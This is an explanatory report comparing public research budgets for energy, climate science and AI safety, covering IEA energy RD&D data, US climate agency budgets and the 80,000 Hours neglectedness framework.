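# Public research budgets for energy, climate science and AI safety compared

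## What is being compared, and why budgets enter the argument

Governments have funded energy research and climate science for decades. In the last few years, several have also begun to fund AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, through new government institutes and grants. Comparing these budgets is one way to judge whether the dangers of AI receive too little money relative to the dangers of climate change. Most people who compare funding for the two use climate finance instead of research budgets. Climate finance includes all public and private money spent on cutting emissions or adapting to a warmer climate. It now totals trillions of dollars, while AI safety spending is in the millions.

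A typical example comes from a discussion forum for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. One contributor, citing estimates from *Nature*, put climate-related financing at around $500 billion a year. The contributor compared this with the $140 million in total that the foundation Open Philanthropy had given to its programme *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which supports technical research to reduce the risk of accidents as well as work on strategy and policy. The contributor called the climate figure around 10,000 times higher and concluded that even someone who thinks climate change is far more pressing might agree that AI safety is much more neglected.

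The $500 billion is a yearly figure, while the $140 million is everything the foundation had given since it started. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3,600, so the 10,000 in the answer is either loose rounding or based on a smaller yearly figure (giving of $50 million a year would produce it). Comparing a yearly figure with a cumulative total weakened the writer's own case, because the gap between the two fields is larger when the $140 million is spread over the years it took to give.

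The two numbers also cover different kinds of money. Climate finance includes money from governments, companies, banks and households, and most of it pays for building and buying equipment such as wind farms. The AI figure covers a single donor. The writer reduced it further because most of the $140 million had gone to OpenAI, which had only a small safety team, and to CSET, a think tank more concerned with arms races and rivalry between states, but made no similar reduction to the climate figure. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since made a closer comparison between philanthropic money for AI safety and philanthropic money for limiting climate change, which it put at roughly $9–15 billion in 2023. Public research budgets can be compared with each other in the same way, although people dispute whether research budgets or total finance are the fairer basis.

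### Why spending stands in for good done

Spending totals matter to this argument because of a method for ranking problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed the first version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, so the method and the $140 million come from the same foundation. The version with numbers is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on careers. It uses the names scale, solvability and neglectedness, and it multiplies the three:

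good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket, scale, is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. The second, solvability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve, which 80,000 Hours estimates by imagining that effort doubles. The third, neglectedness, is the percentage increase in effort that an extra dollar provides. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field that spends $100 million a year and a 0.001% increase for one that spends $100 billion. Multiplying the brackets cancels the intermediate units and leaves good done per dollar.

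Of the three, only neglectedness can be measured from a budget, and the argument that it matters depends on diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar funds something a little worse. Donors and finance ministries want to know the marginal return, the benefit from the next unit of money, but nobody can observe it directly. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If progress equals a constant *k* times the logarithm of spending *R*, each doubling of *R* buys the same amount of progress, and the next dollar buys *k*/*R*. If two problems have the same *k* and matter equally, and one receives a thousand times as much money as the other, a dollar does a thousand times more good in the poorer field. This is why a ratio of budgets alone can seem to show where money should go.

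In the 80,000 Hours scoring table, a problem with $100 billion of direct annual spending scores 0 for neglectedness and one with $100 million scores 6. Every two extra points multiply the estimated value of an extra dollar by ten. On that scale, $140 million scores about 5.7. But the table uses annual spending, and if the foundation had needed five years to give the money away, the yearly figure would be $28 million and the score about 7.1. The estimated value of an extra dollar would then be five times as high.

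80,000 Hours gives several warnings about its own method, two of which apply directly to climate and AI. First, the analyst has to define the problem the same way throughout, because a narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", and alignment research will likewise look more neglected than climate change as a whole. Second, research in one area can indirectly help another. Very little money goes to research on the causes of ageing, yet much ordinary biomedical research helps with it. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort under neglectedness and adjusts for indirect effort under solvability, which works only if the analyst makes that adjustment.

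According to the blog essay *Effective Altruism*, very few people try to solve the equation at all. The forum answer is typical in that it compares spending and leaves out solvability. This strengthens an objection in another essay, *Against neglectedness*, that the neglectedness factor does not account for how steeply returns fall. Two fields might each have $100 million, one with many good proposals waiting for money and the other having already hired nearly everyone competent to do the work. They would be equally neglected, but an extra dollar would achieve far more in the first. The essay also objects that the method fails where progress yields little until all the parts come together at the end, as with a half-built demonstration plant, and that even a shallow look at a field is better evidence than the size of its budget.

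80,000 Hours concedes part of this, allowing that returns might rise at very small scales and that a problem can be neglected for good reasons. A third essay, *Evaluation Frameworks*, treats the three factors as a proxy for true marginal impact, which seems right. A small budget is a reason to examine a field more closely, but on its own it is a weak reason to fund that field.

### What the money pays for

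Energy research is the search for better ways to extract, convert, transport, store and use energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of 32 member countries, has collected figures on public spending on this research since 1974. The total is tens of billions of dollars a year and includes research on fossil fuels and nuclear power, so much of it has no direct connection with climate.

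Climate science budgets fund the satellites, ocean instruments and computer simulations that researchers use to observe, model and explain the climate. The development of cleaner technology falls under the energy budgets.

An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Its staff might check whether a new model can help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, and they also work on better testing methods.

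Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* describes the worry that AIs "won't learn what we want them to learn". Alignment is one part of AI safety research, which also covers testing, security and preventing misuse.

How much of all this is research depends on the definition. Government statisticians generally use the one in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, the current edition of a handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines research and development (R&D) as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge", including work to devise new applications of existing knowledge. To qualify, an activity must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and produce results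 that other people could reproduce or use.

The OECD divides R&D into basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind; applied research, which seeks it for a practical aim; and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. In one of its examples, studying how a class of polymerisation reactions behaves is basic research, tuning one of those reactions to produce a polymer with useful properties is applied research, and scaling the process up from the laboratory is experimental development.

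The IEA adds demonstration to R&D, meaning building a technology at or near full scale for the first time to show that it works. The OECD counts a "technical demonstration" as R&D if it forms an integral part of an R&D project, but excludes a "user demonstration", in which someone runs a near-full-scale prototype in realistic conditions to inform policy or promote the technology. The IEA wants both kinds in its figures, with user demonstrations in a separate table, but excludes deployment, the normal use of technology already on the market. Whether to count demonstration matters because demonstration plants are expensive. When a country builds the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, largely from existing technology, the OECD would count as R&D only the extra cost due to the plant's experimental nature.

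A strict reading of the Frascati rules would also reduce the other budgets. In one of the OECD's examples, keeping daily temperature records is not R&D, but developing a new model for weather prediction is. Routine meteorological and oceanographic surveying is not R&D either. Collecting data solely or mainly for research does count, so a satellite on a research mission would be included but a network of ordinary weather stations would not.

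A similar distinction applies to public testing laboratories. Standard testing and benchmarking don't count as R&D under the OECD's Frascati definition, but developing new or substantially better test methods does. Although the OECD did not have AI in mind here, an AI safety institute does both kinds of work, so its total budget overstates its R&D. Energy research totals are also too high by this definition because they include demonstrations that the OECD would exclude. A fair comparison must either accept some non-R&D spending in every budget or remove it from all of them by the same rule, and published accounts seldom give enough detail to remove it.

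### From request to money spent

Two people can quote different figures for the same programme in the same year and both be right, because public money passes through several stages. Reporting on science budgets most often uses the American terms, which are defined in the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026). The President sends Congress a request, which Congress can raise, cut or ignore. The appropriation Congress enacts gives an agency legal authority to commit money. The agency incurs an obligation when it takes on a legal liability, for instance by signing a contract, and makes an outlay when it pays the bill.

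These stages can be years apart. For fiscal year 2027, which runs from October 1, 2026 to September 30, 2027, the President proposed $8,346 billion of new spending authority across the government, 22% of which would not be paid out until later years. The share is probably higher for research, because Congress often lets agencies hold money for construction and some research projects over several years or indefinitely. Much of the federal total goes to programmes such as Social Security and Medicare, where authority and payment mostly fall in the same year. A laboratory's spending can therefore rise in a year when its appropriation falls.

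Appropriations can also be late, or be cut after they are enacted. Since 1977 Congress has enacted all its regular appropriations bills by the start of the fiscal year only three times. It usually passes stopgap laws that keep agencies running at a specified level until the regular bills are done. After Congress appropriates money, the President may ask it to rescind some, and the administration may withhold that amount for up to 45 days while Congress decides. In 2025 Congress agreed to rescissions of $9.4 billion. Headlines about a drastic cut to a science agency usually refer to a request, which Congress may still reject.

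The IEA has to reconcile such figures across dozens of countries. Its guide for reporting officials lists seven budget stages, from early forecasts to actual outlays. The agency suggests using the budget parliament first approves for preliminary data, and the budget after any changes during the year for final data. Some countries can supply only obligations or outlays. Figures for actual spending come from the institutions that do the research. They are more detailed but may take one or two years to appear.

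Ministers often announce the total for a multi-year programme, so a promise of $500 million over five years may amount to $100 million a year. Comparing that total with another field's annual budget makes the pledge look five times too big. The legislature may also still have to approve the money. The IEA's rule is to assign money for multi-year projects to the years in which governments budget it. If a project has no yearly breakdown, the reporting country divides the total equally across the years.

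## Public energy research: the International Energy Agency's count

Governments worldwide spent about $55 billion on energy research, development and demonstration in 2025, according to the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026). The total combines the budgets that member governments report each year with the agency's estimates for the United States and China, the two largest spenders. Adjusted for inflation, spending in 2024 was about 70% higher than in 2015, although growth has stalled since 2023.

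### How the IEA collects the figures

Reporting on energy research is a condition of IEA membership. *Assessment of the timeliness of RD&D budgets data*, by IEA data manager Leprince (2025), describes the yearly cycle. In December the agency sends each member a questionnaire covering six years of budgets, the last two provisional. Answers are due in February, though some arrive as late as September. The agency releases a first edition of its database in May, a global estimate in June and a final edition in October.

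The IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2026), the latest edition, came out in May, and the next is due in October. It covers the member countries as well as Brazil, Chile and the European Union. Some entries are very old; Greece, for example, last sent figures for 2011.

Governments sort their energy research spending into nearly 300 technologies, from industrial heat pumps to tidal power. In October 2025 the IEA published its first revision of this classification since 2011. It added a category for critical minerals such as lithium and copper, took carbon capture out of the fossil fuel category and divided hydrogen by use, so that research on hydrogen vehicles now falls under transport. The changes affect shares more than totals. A country that studies how to store carbon dioxide underground will appear to spend less on fossil fuels than before, even if its research has not changed.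 The total could rise a little as governments start to report research on mining and refining minerals. *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* still uses the 2011 categories because governments only began reporting under the new ones this year.

Governments also report figures from different stages of the budget. According to the IEA, Estonia reports the money its parliament first approves, Spain its final allocations, Austria what its agencies have committed and Germany what it has paid. Reporting years also differ, so the British figure for 2024 runs from April 2024 to March 2025, while the Australian figure for 2025 starts in July 2024. One large French institution reported money when it spent it, regardless of the project's length, which made the national total so unstable that the French authorities now spread the institution's spending over four years. These differences have little effect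 on a world total, but they can make one country's reported spending rise or fall without any change in policy.

The United States is a bigger problem because its last submission contained data for 2015, and the IEA has since removed its own later estimates from the American entry in the database. The IEA still uses some of those estimates to calculate the total for all members. The *Climate Policy Databases*, from the Climate Policy Lab at Tufts University, cover part of the missing data with a series of energy research appropriations at the US Department of Energy that starts in 1978. The series excludes other federal agencies.

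China is not an IEA member, so the agency estimates its spending from statistical yearbooks and the annual reports of state-owned companies. Money from these companies makes up a significant share of the Chinese total. The IEA says it cannot always separate this money from company research, and some of it may be counted as both.

France, by contrast, leaves its state-owned companies out of its submission because of business secrecy rules. The electricity company EDF spent about $700 million a year on research between 2022 and 2024, none of which is in the French public total. Similar work at a Chinese state company could be included in China's total. For China and several other large emerging economies, the Climate Policy Lab's *Global Public Energy RD&D Expenditures Database* keeps state-owned companies in a separate dataset. That is the better choice for comparing government budgets, because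 a finance ministry could not have given a company's own revenue to another field.

### Size and trend

If spending was about $55 billion in 2024, up 70% since 2015, then it was about $32 billion in 2015 at 2024 prices. The IEA also describes seven years of growth averaging 10% a year, which would have nearly doubled spending (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). The 70% rise and the near doubling are compatible because they cover different periods. Budgets were still falling in 2015, began to recover only around 2017, and fell in 2024 from their 2023 peak.

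Spending fell by a further 2% in 2025, although the totals for 2024 and 2025 both round to $55 billion. The IEA attributes the pause to lower awards from the EU budget after a peak in 2023 and to a cut in US federal funding in 2025. Part of the pause could disappear once the European Commission supplies data on the missing awards. For 2024 and 2025, the database's EU figures include only Euratom, the EU's nuclear research programme, and the climate and energy section of Horizon Europe, its general research programme. They omit the Innovation Fund, which supports first-of-a-kind plants, and the IEA expects to revise them. Members' national budgets, which don't include EU money, rose by 1% in 2024.

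Some of the growth before 2023 also comes from counting more sources of funding. The database has no Euratom figures for the EU before 2021, although Euratom had funded nuclear research for decades. Spain reported only its two main research funding agencies until 2020 and has since added ministries and regional governments. Germany added further ministries and federal states from 2023. These changes are too small to explain most of the rise. Even if the 2015 total had included no EU or Spanish money, the roughly $7.5 billion they now contribute would account for only a third of the increase.

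Some articles on energy research quote a total about half as large. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported $26.5 billion for 2023, and GreenTech Lead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation* gave $26.8 billion for 2024. Both figures come from the IEA's database and are consistent with the $55 billion. They cover the national budgets of the member countries, while the larger total also includes the EU's own energy research budget, which was $5.3 billion in 2024, and spending by countries outside the agency.

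Subtracting the members' $26.8 billion and the EU's $5.3 billion from the world total of $55 billion leaves about $23 billion for non-members. Brazil spent about $1.1 billion in 2023, so China probably accounts for most of the remainder. The IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* (2023) also showed a gap for 2022, with spending of $24.6 billion for members and $43.6 billion for the world, before the agency revised its European data.

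It is easy to confuse the members' total with the worldwide total of $55 billion. *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* compares the members' spending with its 1980 peak and gives the $55 billion in the same sentence, so a reader could reasonably take that figure to be the members' spending. Comparisons with AI safety budgets in a few rich countries should use the members' total, with or without the EU budget, and comparisons with AI safety spending worldwide should use the $55 billion.

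### The 0.1% benchmark

In 1980, after the oil crises of the 1970s, IEA members spent 0.1% of their combined GDP on energy research. Today they spend just under 0.05%. This is more in real terms than they spent in 1980, but their economies have grown faster than their research spending.

The IEA includes EU money when it calculates Europe's share of GDP. If the figure for all members includes it too, removing the EU's $5.3 billion would lower that figure to about 0.04%.

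The IEA wants governments to aim for 0.1% of GDP again, and argues that energy security, mineral supplies, competitiveness, climate change and access to energy together justify it. Its members would need to spend roughly $32 billion more a year in total. Some countries already meet the target. Counting contributions to EU programmes, Spain spent an average of 0.13% of GDP over 2022–2024, France and Belgium 0.11% and Austria 0.10%. Germany spent 0.07%.

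The benchmark shows how much governments managed to spend during an energy crisis, when much of the money went to nuclear power. It is weaker evidence of how much they should spend now, because an additional dollar might achieve more or less than it did in 1980. The 0.1% figure is more useful as a measure of political priority, because it accounts for the size of each economy.

### What the money goes to

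The IEA estimates that 78% of public energy research spending in 2024, or about $43 billion, went to low-emissions technologies. These include renewables, nuclear power, energy efficiency, electricity grids, electric vehicles, energy storage, hydrogen and carbon capture. By default, the IEA also counts spending that it cannot assign to any technology as low-emissions. A large share of China's funding has no breakdown by sector, so the 78% is uncertain and may be too high.

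Older figures suggest that much of the fossil fuel research happens outside the IEA's membership. In 2022, according to the IEA's data explorer, members spent about $1.5 billion on fossil fuels, or 6% of their $24.6 billion total. Worldwide spending outside the low-carbon category was about $8 billion. If most of that $8 billion went to fossil fuels, non-members spent more on fossil fuel research than members did.

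Energy efficiency is now the largest area of members' spending, at almost 30% in 2024. This category includes batteries for electric vehicles. Nuclear power received 60% of members' spending between 1975 and 1984 and receives about 20% now. Total spending is slightly above its 1980 level in real terms, so members spend roughly a third as much on nuclear research as they did then.

Renewables rose from 7% of the members' total in 1990 to 22% in 2010, then fell to 13% in 2022. Hydrogen and fuel cells grew from 3% to 13% between 2018 and 2022. Grid research has a larger share than in any earlier period, which the IEA links to the need for stronger and more resilient networks.

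Nuclear power is the largest item in the public energy research budgets of France, Japan and the United Kingdom. In Germany the largest item is hydrogen, in Denmark renewables, and in Mexico fossil fuels.

Many governments fund energy research for reasons other than climate change. In an IEA survey of more than 270 researchers, investors, company staff and officials, 80% placed energy security among the top three drivers of energy innovation in 2025, ahead of greenhouse gas emissions. In 80,000 Hours' terms, part of the $55 billion is direct effort on climate change and part is indirect effort that happens to help. Research on better batteries cuts emissions whatever the government's motive, but counting the full amount as climate spending makes climate change look less neglected than it is.

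### Who spends it

Europe spent $19 billion on public energy research in 2024, including money from the EU budget. More than half went to energy efficiency and nuclear technologies. The total was 0.08% of Europe's GDP, a much larger share than in the United States or Japan.

The IEA puts China's spending at a similar level to Europe's and estimates it at about 0.07% of Chinese GDP. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because China's GDP was a little under $19 trillion in 2024, and 0.07% of that is about $13 billion, well short of Europe's $19 billion. The higher figure is more consistent with the $23 billion left over for non-members, but the Chinese estimate could easily be wrong by several billion dollars. The IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) nonetheless ranks China first for public funding, ahead of the United States and the European Union. That comparison leaves out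 European countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Norway.

The missing American figure can be estimated by subtracting the other members' budgets from the $26.8 billion total. Europe's national budgets come to about $14 billion, and those of Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Mexico to about $5 billion together, which leaves about $8 billion for the United States. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the figures come from different editions of the data.

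The US federal budget for energy research fell by 8% in 2025, or a little over $600 million on this estimate. That is more than half of the 2% fall in the world total. Some researchers also lost money that Congress had already provided, because officials paused or cancelled spending while they reviewed research priorities. The IEA thinks the fall may be temporary if the government moves the funds to new priorities. For 2026 the administration asked for much deeper cuts. The Climate Policy Lab calculated that the request for energy research at the Department of Energy was $2.9 billion in 2020 dollars, which it called a very significant reduction.

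The table gives national budgets in millions of dollars at 2024 prices, without EU money. Germany, Italy and Spain are absent because the IEA lists zero for each in 2024. Germany spent $1.6 billion the year before, so the zeros almost certainly mean missing data.

| Country | 2021 | 2024 | Share of GDP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,215 | 2,698 | 0.033% |
| France | 2,227 | 2,658 | 0.084% |
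| United Kingdom | 1,547 | 2,085 | 0.057% |
| Canada | 1,163 | 1,561 | 0.070% |
| Norway | 497 | 684 | 0.141% |
| Belgium | 221 | 549 | 0.083% |
| Austria | 280 | 434 | 0.083% |
| Sweden | 303 | 283 | 0.047% |
| Australia | 277 | 125 | 0.007% |

Australia's figure is very low partly because its submission leaves out both the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, a specialist public funder of renewable technology, and the government's direct funding for universities.

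### How the European figure tripled

In its 2025 innovation report, the IEA put 2023 energy research spending from the EU budget at $2.9 billion. A year later, it put the same spending at $9.2 billion. The $6.3 billion difference is more than France, Germany and the United Kingdom together spent on energy research from their national budgets in 2023.

After receiving fuller data from the European Commission, the IEA now counts the whole EU contribution to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that an international consortium is building in France. It added the EU's share of the Clean Hydrogen Partnership, a joint programme with companies and research institutes. It also added Innovation Fund awards that the Commission had left out of earlier submissions because it had not yet given them final approval.

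The hydrogen partnership received at most about $230 million in a year, so ITER and the Innovation Fund must account for nearly all of the increase. The IEA does not say how much came from each. It reports that the Innovation Fund awarded $9 billion to demonstration projects in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with an EU total of $9.2 billion, which also has to cover the $2.9 billion of research the agency had already counted.

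It is debatable whether all of the added money is research. Some of the awards support factories that make early commercial products. Others are promises to pay companies for hydrogen they produce in future, through a scheme called the European Hydrogen Bank. The IEA counts both as public R&D but accepts that they differ from the grants for experiments and development that make up most of its data. The factories look more like the early stages of deployment, which the agency's rules exclude. The hydrogen payments resemble a production subsidy, since they presumably go only to companies that make hydrogen.

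The EU reports the whole value of each Innovation Fund grant in the year it published the call for proposals, although companies receive the money over many years. This exaggerates both the rise to 2023 and the fall afterwards. The yearly totals were $5.4 billion in 2021, $7.6 billion in 2022, $9.2 billion in 2023 and $5.3 billion in 2024, but the 2024 figure does not include the Innovation Fund.

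Changing which spending is counted can therefore triple a public research budget, even if the government does nothing differently. Either European figure is defensible in a comparison with AI safety research. The narrower one is closer to what an AI safety institute does, since no institute builds anything like a steelworks or a hydrogen plant. Excluding demonstration spending from the energy total would be better still, but Germany, Denmark and Finland report it together with R&D.

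### What the count leaves out

The IEA's figures for public energy research consist mostly of grants. Governments also support new energy technology with cheap loans, purchases of shares, guarantees to lenders, tax breaks and promises to buy a plant's output. The IEA puts this support at billions of dollars a year but leaves it out, because few governments publish what their loans and tax breaks for energy innovation are worth.

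The omission affects some countries more than others. A government that supports a demonstration plant with a grant has a bigger research budget in the IEA's data than one that gives the same support through a tax credit. Most of the omitted support goes to large first plants, which are too risky for ordinary lenders and too expensive for research grants, so counting it would mainly increase the demonstration part of the total.

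The public total also excludes company research (over $160 billion in 2024) and venture capital. The IEA's separate figure for total energy investment leaves out R&D, according to its *Tracking energy investment* (2026), so the $55 billion is not part of the much larger sums spent on power stations, grids and oil wells.

### Austria as a small example

Austria spent $434 million on energy research in 2024, up about 70% from $256 million in 2022. This was under 1% of the world total. Efficiency receives the most, followed by renewables and hydrogen.

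The Austrian Energy Agency compiles the figures for the government. It asks research organisations and universities how much of their own money they spent on energy research, and gets details of grants and contracts from the agencies that fund them. It estimates that the survey captures more than 95% of government spending and more than 80% of university spending. The survey excludes state-owned companies, money that Austrian researchers win from European programmes, and Austria's payments into the EU budget.

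This last exclusion explains why Austria has two different percentages. Its national spending was 0.083% of GDP in 2024, but its figure in the IEA's ranking is 0.10%, which is an average for 2022–2024 that includes an estimate of Austria's contribution to EU energy research. National spending was lower in the earlier years, so the average without EU money is only about 0.066%. Roughly a third of the spending that brings Austria up to the benchmark therefore goes through the EU, and the size of that third depends on European data that the IEA has just revised.

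The Austrian submission also shows how loosely a country can define energy research. It draws on programmes for the circular economy and climate-neutral cities, which fund more than energy technology. It also draws on a programme called Austrian Climate Research, so the energy total may already include some money for studying the climate itself.

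## Public climate science: satellites, observation and modelling

No international body collects climate science budgets the way the IEA collects energy research budgets, and governments have no agreed list of what counts as climate science. The money also comes from more sources than it does for energy research. Space agencies pay for satellites, weather services for forecasting models, research councils for university grants, and energy and farming ministries for their own studies. Most of these bodies would call only part of that work climate science.

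Anyone who wants a total for public spending on climate research has to compile it. A government can ask each agency how much of its spending counts as climate research and add up the answers. A researcher can instead search grant descriptions for phrases such as "global warming", which works well for university projects but misses most satellites and government laboratories.

### The American total

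Congress set up the US Global Change Research Program in 1990 to coordinate work that now spans 15 federal agencies and departments, but gave it no research money to distribute. Each agency receives its own appropriation, decides how much of it supports the programme and reports that amount. The programme adds up these amounts for its annual report. *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives 2023 as the last fiscal year with a published total.

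*Our Changing Planet* (2024), from the U.S. Global Change Research Program, gives that total as $4,221 million, about half of the rough $8 billion estimate for American energy research. The Biden administration requested $5,140 million for 2024. The Congressional Research Service gives a slightly higher total for 2023 and adjusts earlier years for inflation. The table shows the largest contributors in millions of 2023 dollars.

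| | 1990 | 2010 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 763 | 1,350 | 1,597 | 1,727 | 1,774 |
| National Science Foundation | 86 | 384 | 267 | 709 | 836 |
| Department of Commerce | 28 | 434 | 333 | 478 | 588 |
| Department of Energy | 78 | 205 | 278 | 328 | 380 |
| Department of the Interior | 20 | 76 | 41 | 222 | 252 |
| All agencies | 1,028 | 2,668 | 2,677 | 3,653 | 4,247 |

The total did not change between 2010 and 2020 and then rose by more than a third in a single year. Almost two-thirds of that rise came from the National Science Foundation, whose figure went up 2.7 times, and the Interior Department, whose figure went up more than fivefold. Agencies' research programmes rarely grow that fast, so the two agencies more likely began to count work they were already paying for, much as the IEA's European energy figure tripled when the Commission sent fuller data. If so,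 the growth since 2020 is a poor measure of how much more climate research the country was doing.

"Global change" also covers more than climate. The law that created the programme defines it to include changes in land productivity, water, atmospheric chemistry and ecosystems. However, the Defense Department takes part in the programme and pays for ocean and sea-ice prediction, but has not recently reported any spending.

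The total depends most on which satellites are counted. The programme leaves out most satellites and instruments that agencies first built for operational purposes, such as weather forecasting, even though climate researchers depend on their data. It also leaves out the Energy Department's supercomputers. The Congressional Research Service says the programme excludes satellite systems in general, but NASA's figure suggests that the exclusion is narrower. The $1.8 billion NASA reported for 2023 is more than four-fifths of what its whole Earth Science Division received two years later, and NASA probably could not have reached that amount without counting its research satellites.

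The series may not resume. The programme's small coordinating office had a budget of $8.1 million in 2020 and mostly contract staff. News organisations reported in April 2025 that the government had cancelled the contract for the office, and by July the programme's website was offline. Work on the next National Climate Assessment, which the law requires every four years, has reportedly stopped too. For the years since 2023, the best evidence comes from the budgets of individual agencies, above all NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service, manages fisheries and studies the oceans and atmosphere.

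### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

*Science Funding for FY26 Secured* (bwebster, 2026), written for the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, compares President Trump's request for fiscal year 2026 with what Congress approved. The 2027 requests came out in April 2026. All figures are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| | 2025 appropriation | 2026 request | 2026 appropriation | 2027 request |
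|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Earth Science | 2,195 | 1,033 | 2,153 | about 1,020 |
| NASA science, all fields | 7,334 | 3,900 | 7,250 | about 3,900 |
| NOAA | 6,183 | 4,515 | 6,171 | about 4,500 |

For 2026 the administration wanted to cut NASA's Earth Science budget by 53% and NOAA's by 27%. It also wanted to close NOAA's Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, which runs the agency's laboratories and pays for joint institutes with universities. Axios' *New NOAA document spells out further deep Trump cuts* (2025) reported that some of the office's work would have moved to the National Weather Service and the rest would have ended. Eos, an earth science magazine, reproduced a line from NOAA's budget document that read "Total, Climate Research: $0".

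Congress rejected almost all of this. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next*, the Senate approved the bill by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on January 23, 2026. The bill cut NASA Earth Science by 2% and NOAA by 0.2%. Congress kept the research office but moved some of its programmes to the weather service. This could make NOAA's research spending look smaller in future comparisons, even where the same scientists are doing the same work.

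The administration then requested nearly the same cuts for 2027. Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) puts the Earth Science request at $1.02 billion, 52.6% below the 2026 appropriation. NASA as a whole would lose $5.6 billion, $3.4 billion of it from science, according to Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration (Dreier, 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). The administration again proposed closing NOAA's research office.

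The House appropriations committee approved $6 billion for NASA science, $2 billion more than the request and $1.3 billion less than the year before, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The committee was more generous to NOAA. The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026) puts the House figure at $5.8 billion, or nearly $6.5 billion including transfers and money recovered from earlier years. NOAA's research office would stay open with 2% less money. A Senate draft released in November has $6.2 billion for NOAA and also keeps the office. In *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (2026), the meteorologist Alan Gerard reads the draft as keeping funding for NASA, NOAA and the National Science Foundation level or raising it slightly.

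By early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year, Congress had passed neither version. The agencies were running on a stopgap law that broadly continued 2026 spending and was due to expire on December 11. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, reported that the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap, to March 31. That would leave the decision to the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. So far, the request to halve NASA's Earth Science budget has not affected what Congress appropriates.

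How the agencies spent the 2026 money is much harder to establish. In April, more than halfway through the fiscal year, members of Congress were still pressing NASA for its overdue operating plan, which sets out how it will spend the year's money, according to Particle.news' *Congress Rebukes Trump's 2027 NASA Budget, Eyes Last Year as Baseline*. The Planetary Society's newsletter (*The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026*) mentions cancelled science grants and complaints from both parties about a lack of transparency, but not how much money was involved.

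Staff numbers indicate cuts since 2024 that the appropriations alone do not. NOAA had over 12,200 full-time posts in 2024 and just over 11,000 in 2026, a fall of about a tenth, while its appropriation hardly changed. Dreier says that NASA lost a fifth of its staff in 2025. These figures are only indirect evidence about climate science, because they don't separate climate scientists from other staff, and an agency with fewer employees can still spend its full appropriation on contracts.

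NOAA also received extra funding outside its annual appropriations from two laws passed under Biden, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, but that funding ended in 2026. Its regular funding was already lower than in 2018 after inflation. Even if Congress rejected every proposed cut and kept regular funding flat in 2027, NOAA would have less to spend than in 2026.

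### Satellites and weather services

NOAA's research office gets $0.70 billion of the agency's roughly $6.45 billion budget for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Satellites and data get $1.74 billion and the weather service gets $1.35 billion. The rest pays for fisheries, coastal work, ships, aircraft and administration.

The size of NOAA's contribution to climate science depends on which of its activities are counted. The Commerce Department, which for this purpose means NOAA and a standards institute, reported $588 million in climate research to the Global Change Research Program for 2023. NOAA's research office alone comes to $700 million, but some of that pays for weather research and for Sea Grant, a coastal education and research programme. Adding the satellites raises the total to about $2.4 billion, and adding the weather service raises it to about $3.8 billion,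 more than six times what the department reported.

The OECD does not count routine weather observation as research, which supports one of the lower figures, because NOAA's satellites exist mainly to produce forecasts. But climate scientists need long, unbroken records of temperature, rainfall and ice, and many of these come from instruments bought for weather forecasting. If forecasting agencies stopped paying for them, climate scientists would have to find the money or lose the records. The low figure is therefore a reasonable measure of what a government spends on climate research, but it understates what that research costs.

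Lawmakers and officials have argued over the same boundary. The administration's 2027 request would close the research office but raise the weather service's budget by $8 million to $1.368 billion, according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The administration wants research moved "closer to operations". At a hearing in April, one member of Congress objected that ending research grants would hold back improvements in flash-flood warnings. He was referring to the Texas floods of July 2025, when flooding on the Guadalupe River killed 135 people, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. He defended the research because it helps forecasters, which is also a reason not to count all of it as climate science.

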